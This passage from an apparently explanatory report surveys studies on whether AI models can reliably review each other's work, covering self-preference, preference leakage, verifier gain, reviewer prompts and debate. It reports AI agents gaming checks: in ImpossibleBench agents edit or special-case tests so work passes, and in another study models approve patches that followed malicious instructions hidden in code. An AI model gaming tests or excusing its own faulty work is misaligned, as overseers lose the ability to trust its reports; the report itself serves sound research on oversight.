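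Such a link can arise through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favors models that learned from its own outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a Mistral model and a Qwen model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained models against each other in pairs.

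The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because the score only compares judges with each other, and two judges with the same bias would also score zero.

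Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers, using GPT and Gemini models:

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

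An indirect link through training data therefore produced more bias than a shared model family. All the students were Mistral models, so no one could have told from their brand that a GPT or Gemini judge might favor them. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

Much of the bias seems to come from presentation. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones, and larger on programming and writing. A reviewer asked to find a sequence of events in which a customer pays twice may therefore be less biased than one asked to rate the quality of the code. But the experiment measured preferences between whole answers, so it can't show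 whether a related reviewer also misses more defects.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a guide for organizations that use several AI agents, recommends judges with "meaningfully different training lineages". Buyers can rarely verify lineage, but they can use CAPA to measure how similar two models are. CAPA can be calculated from the models' answers to a set of questions and an answer key, without their internal probabilities.

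### From exam questions to long work

Multiple-choice benchmarks could understate how often two models miss the same defect, because each question lists the right answer among its options. In the retry code, the defect occurs when the bank's reply is lost, a possibility that isn't listed anywhere in the pull request. Two models could both know that a lost reply leads to a double payment, and choose that option in an exam, yet both fail to think of it while reading 400 lines of code.

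Benchmarks could also overstate the risk from shared mistakes. A reviewer can run the code or check the bank's documentation, which may reveal an error that both models would make from memory. A reviewer of long work also has several chances to notice a problem, for instance in the code itself and again in a test that never simulates a lost reply. These benchmarks also don't measure false alarms, because every question requires an answer, so models are never given correct work that they should leave alone.

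If two models' errors are highly correlated on a benchmark, there is reason to doubt that the models will be independent reviewers. A low correlation is only weak evidence that they will be.

The newest models in these comparisons are from Chen's pool and date from the first half of 2026. The trend toward more similar errors was found in models available by mid-2025, and extending it to the models of late 2026 would be a guess. The older benchmarks can't show whether the trend has continued, because strong models make too few errors on them. Chen's best model got only four of the 330 MATH-500 questions wrong after the audit. Even if a second model failed the same four, that would be too few to estimate φ precisely.

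## Experiments on models from different families checking each other

Benchmarks show which questions two models both get wrong, but a model reviewing work is given an answer to judge. It may accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake or because the answer resembles its own work. Researchers test how often each happens by having models judge their own and each other's answers.

### Self-preference

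Much of the work on self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model to choose the better of two summaries without telling it who wrote them. Each model saw every pair in both orders, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

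If two judges applied the same standard, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 40% of the time. For every pair of models, the sum was above 100%. A difference in quality can't explain that, but a difference in taste could, since a model may write the kind of summary it rates highly.

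Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 told its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the versions that recognized their own summaries best also preferred them most. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary labeled as their own even when the label was false. The researchers don't claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference. A company can remove the author's name from a pull request more easily than the author's style.

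A summary has no answer key, so a model that prefers its own summary may be right that it is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting an independent rating of quality from the score a model gives its own answer. It still finds some self-preference, including in models trained to reason at length.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions, where correctness could be checked. On mathematics questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly, the largest Qwen model was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

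Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge is right and its rival wrong on 95 questions, and the judge is wrong and its rival right on five others. If the judge chooses its own answer on 90 of the 95 and four of the five, about 96% of those choices are correct, yet it accepts 80% of its own errors, and a reviewer's miss rate depends only on this second figure.

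Even the 86% doesn't prove that the judge favored its own work, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for the other model's 35% of the time, only the five-percentage-point difference counts as self-preference.

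Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, using 16 models. According to their introduction, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. In the abstract, the 89.6% refers to a different quantity, but the results for individual models fit the introduction's version.

Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models answering open-ended requests. Among Qwen2.5 models, it was about zero or slightly negative for those with up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. However, three other models decided which answers were worse, so some of this could reflect different standards for what makes a good answer.

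The correction matters less to a company that wants to catch defects. If the judge accepts its own wrong answer and another model's identical one, it shows no self-preference, but it has missed the error both times. Replacing the model that wrote the answer wouldn't help, but using a judge that doesn't make the same mistake would.

Chen and colleagues left the study of bias toward models of the same family for later work. In the preference leakage experiment, Li and colleagues found that judges somewhat favored the students of models related to them. This finding does not show whether a model also accepts more wrong answers from related models.

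### Verifier gain across 37 models

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on nine benchmarks. A solver model answered each question, and a verifier model reasoned step by step before judging the answer correct or incorrect. The main comparison covered 21 models that had received further training after learning to predict text. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families.

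To measure how much a verifier helps, Lu and colleagues defined

verifier gain = verifier's precision − solver's accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The verifier's precision is 54/70, or 77%, a gain of 17 percentage points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If it accepted 32 of the wrong answers instead, its precision would be 54/86, or 63%, and the gain would be only three points.

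A verifier's accuracy can be misleading. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Verifier gain estimates the improvement when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure for 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains correlated with the actual gains, and the correlation was stronger when solvers had up to ten attempts than when they had up to three.

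But the measure doesn't account for false alarms. In the first example, a verifier that accepted only five correct answers and no wrong ones would have the maximum gain of 40 points, although the solver would need about 20 attempts for each accepted answer. Such a verifier would be a poor reviewer for an engineer who had to investigate every rejection.

Cross-family checking produced the largest gains, and self-checking produced smaller gains than same-family checking. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. They were therefore more useful for checking other families' work, but no better at improving their own.

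Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the text into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. The verifier accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Gains from cross-family checking fell as similarity rose. Gains from same-family checking were too small to show a strong trend.

Favoritism may explain the small gains from self-checking, but Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains may instead be small because some models already check their work as they answer. The remaining errors are ones that the model's own checking tends to miss, so a second check by the same model adds little. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

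Lu and colleagues also define "family" more narrowly than usual, counting Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although they have the same developer. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. As a result, 17 of the 21 models in the main comparison are Qwen models or derived from one, and more than half of the possible cross-family pairs consist of two such models. The study is therefore weaker evidence for choosing a reviewer from a different company than for choosing one that reasons differently.

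The gains also depended on the task. They were largest for Sudoku, two sets of school mathematics problems, and 3SAT, a logic problem that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A Sudoku grid is easier to check than to solve, because checking only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Gains were smaller on questions that required scientific knowledge, social science or common sense. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it, so a verifier that lacks that knowledge can't do much. Gains were also smaller for matrix multiplication, where the verifier had no obvious shortcut.

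The payment service involves both kinds of checking. A reviewer can trace the retry code and find that it creates keys repeatedly, but the reviewer has to already know the bank's one-day limit on keys or look it up.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. They gave six small open models medical images, such as X-rays, and questions about them. The models then judged the answers in new sessions. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

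A high acceptance rate could just mean that a model accepts nearly everything. Jin and colleagues therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer, without revealing which model had written it. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. They analyzed these with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log-odds of acceptance = reviewer + author + dataset + own answer + random effects.

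The reviewer term accounts for some models being more lenient than others, and the author term accounts for some models' mistakes being easier to accept. The "own answer" term, estimated separately for each reviewer, is the additional effect of that reviewer judging its own work. The random effects allow for differences between questions, between individual answers, and in how each reviewer handles each question. Without them, the analysis would treat repeated judgments of the same question as independent evidence.

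All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. If a reviewer would accept another model's wrong answer 70% of the time, it would accept its own about 84% of the time at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 95% of the time at 8.53.

Jin and colleagues then checked whether the models preferred their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, models accepted their own correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers. For wrong answers, the difference was about 18 points. The preference for their own answers was therefore larger when the answers were wrong, by an average of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Much of this effect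 came from one model, Gemma-4, and none of the six models had a significant odds ratio for it after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that models accept their own errors is much stronger than the evidence that they favor their own answers more when those answers are wrong.

Models can do this without recognizing their own text. If a model mistakes the left lung for the right, it may do so again when it judges the answer. In another test, the models retried questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. A second session of the same model is therefore often not independent, even if it can't see the author's answer.

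Jin and colleagues also tested repeated self-review. Each model judged its own answer, then revised it using the verdict and explanation, for five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When a model accepted its own wrong answer, the favorable verdict gave it little reason to change that answer.

MirageCheck, the proposed remedy, uses the same model but gives it a narrower question. The model first answers the original question again without seeing its earlier answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a question about the image that would decide between them. A new session then examines the image without seeing either answer, and another session decides which answer the observation supports.

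On average, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier method. It required about nine requests to the model per answer and also rejected more correct answers. On one dataset, it rejected 31% of correct answers, while ordinary self-checking rejected about 15%. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, its accuracy was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

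### Separating family from capability

A reviewer from another family is usually also stronger or weaker than the original, so the effect of family is hard to isolate. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models that solved more problems were generally better judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the benchmark. If a company replaces its reviewer with a stronger model from another developer and catches more defects, it can't tell whether independence or capability caused the improvement.

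Lu and colleagues' main comparison avoids part of this problem, because it uses the same verifier in all three settings. But the solvers change, and this affects verifier gain even if the verifier behaves identically. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them:

| Solver's accuracy | Verifier's precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10 points |
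| 60% | 77% | 17 points |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points |

A strong verifier's own answers resemble the first row, while the other families' answers include many from weaker models, so the verifier would show a larger cross-family gain even without any bias. The rate at which it accepts wrong answers doesn't have this arithmetic problem, but a strong model's few errors tend to be on hard questions, where any reviewer would probably miss more errors.

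The effect of authorship can also be real but too small to justify changing reviewers. Suppose A is a stronger model than B, and they miss these shares of each other's defects:

| Reviewer | Defects written by A | Defects written by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% missed | 20% missed |
| B | 50% missed | 40% missed |

A's defects are harder for both models to find, and A is the better reviewer of both models' work. A's miss rate is 20 percentage points higher on its own defects than on B's, while B's is 10 points lower on its own than on A's. Averaging these differences (+20 and −10) cancels out the difficulty of each author's defects and leaves five points, which is how much reviewing its own work raises a model's miss rate. A company that uses A as author and can have only one reviewer should still choose A, because B would miss half of A's defects and A would miss fewer.

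Jin and colleagues' regression makes the same kind of adjustment with six models. Roytburg and colleagues instead control for difficulty by comparing two wrong answers to the same question. These designs better isolate the effect of a model judging its own work, and both studies find that some of that effect remains after the adjustment. But neither isolates the effect of model family. Jin and colleagues' models include two relatives from Google, Gemma-4 and MedGemma, and the regression treats them as unrelated.

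Li and colleagues' preference leakage experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of lineage, because the student models in each comparison started from the same base model. However, it measured the judges' preferences rather than the defects they missed.

A company could compare families more fairly by first testing candidate reviewers on defects from an author unrelated to any of them. It could then choose two reviewers with similar catch rates and similar false alarm rates, one from the same family as the model whose work is under review and one from another family, and give both the same set of that model's defects. If the reviewer from the other family catches more, a general difference in ability is an unlikely explanation.

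### Small models and questions with known answers

The largest model in Lu and colleagues' study has 72 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. Jin and colleagues used models with roughly 4 to 8 billion. Experimenters can run such models thousands of times at low cost and keep the versions fixed, but these models are weaker than the ones many companies use. The medical models' verdicts were wrong nearly half the time, so the exact rates at which they accepted errors are a poor guide to how often the most capable models would accept them.

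The direction of the results may carry over better. Stronger models accepted more of their own errors in both Chen's and Lu's experiments, and in some of Roytburg's results the remaining self-preference grew with model size. These results give no reason to expect that greater capability alone will make a model good at reviewing its own mistakes. But stronger models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of defects that get through can still fall.

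Many current models reason before giving a verdict by default, which complicates the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that this reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With their stricter baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it reduced self-preference. Both findings can be right if reasoning helps a judge detect wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. Reasoning doesn't make self-checking as good as an outside check, because Lu and colleagues' verifiers all reasoned first and still gained least from checking their own answers.

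Questions with known answers let researchers count misses and false alarms without relying on another fallible judge. However, the verifier only has to accept or reject a single answer, whereas a code reviewer first has to find the fault. GitHub's results with cross-family review come from real coding work, so they are more relevant to code review.

Even among questions with known answers, miss rates vary widely by subject. In a comparison by Jin and colleagues, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. A company therefore can't assume that a reviewer with a low miss rate on mathematics will also miss few errors in payment code.

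## Experiments on what the reviewer sees and what role it is given

A company can also make a review more independent without changing the model, by changing what the reviewer reads or its role. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several such changes with using an outside model, on a single set of planted errors.

### Same session, new session or another model

According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each of these 30 pieces, 150 in all. Some were false statements or contradictions, and others were gaps, such as missing functionality or no way to recover from a failure. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work under ten conditions. Each condition had three reviews of each piece, for a total of 900 sessions.

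A program compared the reviewers' reports with the list of planted errors. Recall is the catch rate, and precision is the share of reported defects that matched a planted error. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a reviewer needs both to score well. Song calculated all three for each session and then averaged them. These are eight of the ten conditions:

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
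|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Conversation and work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | Conversation, work and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, new session | Work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work and original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
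| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

After Song excluded one same-session run of doubtful origin, Claude's F1 was 1.5 points higher when it reviewed the work in a new session than when it reviewed it in the session where it had written it. That difference isn't statistically significant, and neither is GPT-5.4's lead over Claude in a new session. With only 30 pieces of work, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

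A second pass in the same session did significantly worse than a new session. Some of the low score may be because Claude was told to look again, especially at parts the first review had not mentioned, and so had less reason to repeat its correct findings. But the two passes combined still matched only 53 of the 150 errors in Song's first run, while two new sessions matched 64.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, each in a new session without the original request, together matched 85 errors (56.7%), compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. The difference is significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points). Both figures are the highest in their ranges. Across different combinations of runs, the mixed pair matched 44.7% to 56.7% and two Claude reviews matched 30.0% to 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total only to 58.0%.

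The two models still missed many of the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude caught 56 and GPT-5.4 caught 64, including 35 that both caught. Both missed 65, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent (φ ≈ 0.31). GPT-5.4 caught 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed.

The mixed pair didn't significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, the mixed pair matched 57% of errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52%. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this work. Song used only one model at each level of capability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of model family.

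Claude in a new session had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the errors in code (40.0% against 36.7%), but Claude had the higher F1 because a larger share of its reports matched a planted error. On the tutorials, every outside model scored higher than Claude under any condition. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and each kind of work had only ten examples.

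This is a single-author preprint, and its measurements are rough. The matching program could credit a report that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem, and it counted reports of real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms. Song didn't check the matches by hand. The work was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct reports. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, although none of its reports mentioned them.

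The results may also understate how much a fresh session helps when it removes the reasoning that produced an error. Claude planted the errors on purpose, in separate sessions, so the conversation in which it wrote the work probably contained no argument for them. In the payment service, the agent's conversation does contain the argument that unique keys make retries safe.

### Withholding the conversation

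In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with errors that models made while working. The models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' tests then showed which patches worked.

The researchers measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model saw the patch in a new session, 0.92 when it rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings rose most for faulty patches, where leniency does the most harm. In another test, the patches followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, and models were five times as likely to approve a patch within the conversation that produced it as outside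 it.

Telling a model in a new session that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The leniency therefore seems to come from the conversation itself, and removing the author's name from a pull request would do little to reduce it. The new session still included a description of the issue, so the reviewer knew what the patch was for.

A new session doesn't give the model new knowledge. In Song's experiment, Claude's same-session and new-session reviews shared 60% of their matched errors, about as many as two reviews under the same condition. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and didn't test long conversations, where the author's reasoning might have more influence or might fade.

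*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), which Song cites, found that an earlier generation of models became less accurate when they tried to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Current reasoning models already do some of this checking as they answer, which may leave less for a later self-check to find. More reasoning also doesn't reliably remove a model's leniency toward its own work. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason and found no consistent effect on how favorably it rated its own code. They tested this on one model from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

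### Withholding the requirements

A reviewer who reads the original request may check only whether the work follows it, and overlook a mistake that the request doesn't mention. Withholding the request avoids this, but then the reviewer can't recognize defects that are apparent only when the work is compared with the request.

Song's overall results slightly favor withholding the request. Without it, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these changes for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if its failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. Claude scored 4.8 points higher without the request, but that difference was not significant.

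GPT-5.4's average barely changed without the request, but its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. These differences are untested and come from ten pieces of each type, but they make sense. A reader can notice that a talk contradicts itself without knowing what the speaker asked for, but often has to know a function's purpose to tell whether it is wrong.

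Missing context can also cause false alarms. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for code review on real projects, traces most false alarms to a poor understanding of the context and unfamiliarity with the project's conventions. A reviewer of the retry code who doesn't know that the bank pays once per key can't tell whether a new key is harmless. The reviewer should therefore get the bank's documentation and the engineer's original requirement. The agent's restatement of that requirement is less useful because the agent may have misread it.

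### Showing the author's description

The agent's pull request description repeats its argument about unique keys. UT Austin's course slides, *Models should verify each other*, recommend giving the reviewer the change and the code but not the author's diagnosis. Commercial review tools, however, often show the model the author's description. PR-Agent and CodeRabbit both do, according to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

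Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect of shorter statements about the code. They gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and a harmless counterpart of each, and changed only the text that introduced the code. Telling the models that an automated analysis had marked the function safe lowered Qwen3 Coder's catch rate by 18 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 12, compared with a neutral introduction. The milder statement that the function had passed its pre-merge checks lowered them by 5 and 2 points. GPT 5.2's catch rate barely changed after it read that the code was safe.

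Attributing the code to a principal security engineer reduced the catch rates of several open models by 7 to 17 points but slightly raised GPT 5.2's.

The agent's description resembles the stronger statement with a plausible reason added, which could make it more persuasive. However, the description also covers what the change should do, and a mismatch with the code can reveal a defect. To keep this benefit, the reviewer could report its findings first and then compare the code with the description.

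### Telling the reviewer to find faults

Shahriar and colleagues also changed the task. Asking the model to identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines raised the average catch rate by 16 points over a neutral instruction, while asking it to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered the rate by 3.5 points.

But false alarms rose almost as much. Across all the changes of wording tested, each additional point of catch rate came with 0.99 more points of false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, as its catch rate rose by 17 points and its false alarm rate by 23 between the verification and violation versions. Whatever the wording, only about half of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable. Flagging functions at random would have done about as well, since half of all the functions were vulnerable.

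In practice, most changes are sound, so an equal rise in both rates produces many more false alarms than catches. In the earlier example of 100 defective changes and 900 sound ones, a rise of 16 points in both rates would stop 16 more defective changes and 144 more sound ones. That is nine false alarms for each extra defect caught, compared with about four when adding a second reviewer. The true ratio may be lower, because each harmless function in the experiment closely resembled a vulnerable one, and ordinary code may be easier to clear.

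Some of the added catches are also doubtful. Shahriar and colleagues looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 flagged only when told that a security expert had written them. All nine counted as catches, but the model named the actual vulnerability in two. It was partly right in two others and described a different problem in the remaining five.

Asking a reviewer to explain its verdict can make it stricter, even if the instructions don't tell it to look for faults. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged solutions to short programming exercises. When it also had to explain its verdict, it accepted no faulty solutions, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) likewise reports more misjudgments when reviewers had to explain their verdicts and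 suggest corrections.

Warning the reviewer about false alarms can do even more harm. In one introduction, Shahriar and colleagues stated that correctly identifying safe code prevents unnecessary delays, and this lowered the average catch rate by 25 points. A company that wants fewer false alarms would do better to ask the reviewer for proof of each defect than to warn it about the delays false alarms cause.

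An adversarial role can also direct attention to different parts of the code. In a small case study, Song had three models audit two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and a software architect. On average, reports by the same model in two different roles shared 23% of their findings, and reports by two models in the same role shared 15%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real defects. Song also didn't repeat a role with the same model, so some of the variation may be random.

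### Auditing the author's reasoning

A reviewer could also read the reasoning behind the work, which might expose a false assumption that isn't visible in the result. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that 87% of respondents had chosen a particular wrong option. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and an auditor from another model family then read the question, the hint and Qwen's full reasoning before giving the final answer. The auditor's instructions didn't mention bias.

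The table shows each auditor's average accuracy over four kinds of hint. Qwen alone scored 77.6%.

| Auditor | Answering alone | After reading Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

Kimi-K2.5 scored highest of the models working alone but lowest as an auditor. On questions with the false majority, its score fell from 87.5% alone to 40.0% as an auditor. Deference to Qwen can't explain the drop, because Qwen scored 83.0% on the same questions and copying its answers would have given Kimi about that score.

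The format of the test may be part of the cause. The audit prompt that Wang and colleagues published specifies "A or B" as the answer, although the questions can have up to ten options. An auditor that followed this literally could not have given many of the right answers. But Kimi scored 80.5% as an auditor when the hint was an irrelevant remark, so the format is unlikely to be the only cause.

The study gives a company good reason to test an auditor on the author model's actual work instead of relying on the auditor's own benchmark score, although its cross-family tests used only one author model and it has no confidence intervals. When Wang and colleagues chose an auditor for each kind of hint, relying mainly on results from half of the questions, accuracy on the other half was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when they used GPT-4o every time. The gain came from using GLM-5 when the hint was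 the user's own opinion, and the method required knowing in advance which kind of hint each question contained.

Code review may be safer if the reviewer reaches a verdict before it sees the author's reasoning. A separate session could then read the reasoning and list its assumptions for someone to check, such as what the bank does with a repeated request.

### Debate between models

In a debate, a second model challenges the review before the author acts on it. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer commented on a pull request and a critic examined the comments. The two exchanged messages until they agreed. Both were Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the critic had a different role but the same lineage.

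The test used 100 real pull requests and measured how well the comments matched those of human reviewers. A single reviewer had an F1 of 0.495, and two reviewers working separately had 0.503. A reviewer and critic together scored lower, at 0.457. In one case, the reviewer approved a faulty change and the critic raised a real problem, but the critic dropped its objection after the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. In another, the critic accepted all the reviewer's tentative concerns and added one of its own, which produced more false alarms.

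Qiu and Gill then required a critic that disagreed to cite code contradicting the reviewer's comment or to mark its objection as lacking such evidence. In the second case, the reviewer had to find code that settled the matter and drop the comment if the code refuted it. F1 rose to 0.533. But they wrote these rules after studying failures on these pull requests and didn't test them on new ones, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The measure also counts a real defect as a false positive if the human reviewers missed it.

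In a separate test, the same model solved 87% of 105 programming problems with the original version of the debate and 77% with a single reviewer. Some of the gain may come from additional revisions, because the author could revise its code several times during the debate but only once after the single review.

Adding more debaters doesn't solve the problem of false agreement. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some told to refute the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. The UT Austin slides recommend limiting the number of rounds. Reaching the limit doesn't count as approval, and a person decides any serious dispute that remains.

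### Two prompts for the payment service

For the retry code, both of the following prompts would go to a new session with the change, read-only access to the rest of the code, and the bank's documentation. Neither reviewer would see the agent's conversation, reasoning or description. The first prompt is neutral:

> This change should make the payment service try again when the bank's reply does not arrive. No customer may pay twice for the same order. Use the bank's documentation to decide whether the change meets these requirements. For each defect, give the line, the conditions that trigger it and the result. If you find no defect, say so.

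The second is adversarial:

> This change should make the payment service try again when the bank's reply does not arrive. No customer may pay twice for the same order. Use the bank's documentation to look for a sequence of events in which a customer pays twice. Consider lost replies, late replies and retries on the following day. For each sequence, list the events in order, cite the code responsible and write a test that reproduces the double payment. If the code prevents every sequence you try, list those sequences and report no defect.

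The two prompts open with identical requirements, so the reviewers work to the same standard. The adversarial prompt asks for a test because an engineer can run it to see whether the defect is real. The adversarial prompt also covers less than the neutral one. If the new code wrote customers' account numbers to a public log, a reviewer given the neutral prompt would be more likely to find the problem, although neither prompt's stated requirements mention privacy.

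The company can compare the prompts by running each one several times on the agent's code and on a corrected version that reuses the key and stops retrying before the bank discards the key. A reviewer that reports a double payment in both versions hasn't recognized the defect, even though its report on the agent's code would count as a catch.

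## Evidence the author did not write: tests, sources and records

Both prompts tell the reviewer to use the bank's documentation. If the reviewer had only the agent's pull request, it would find that the description, code and tests agree, because the agent based all three on the same misunderstanding about unique keys. To check whether the agent's account is true, the reviewer needs to know what the real bank does when a second key arrives, which the agent's own simulated bank can't show.

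Outside evidence can be a test, an original source, a proof that a program has checked, or a log of who did each step. All of these can fail, but researchers have mostly measured the failures of tests.

### Tests the author can change

A test that existed before the work began is independent of the author at first. But a coding agent can often edit the test file, or write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected result.

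Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents do this. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by changing the expected answer from 2 to 3. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A solution that met the specification would fail the altered tests, so they counted every pass as cheating.

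One study used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of them when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two checks contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%.

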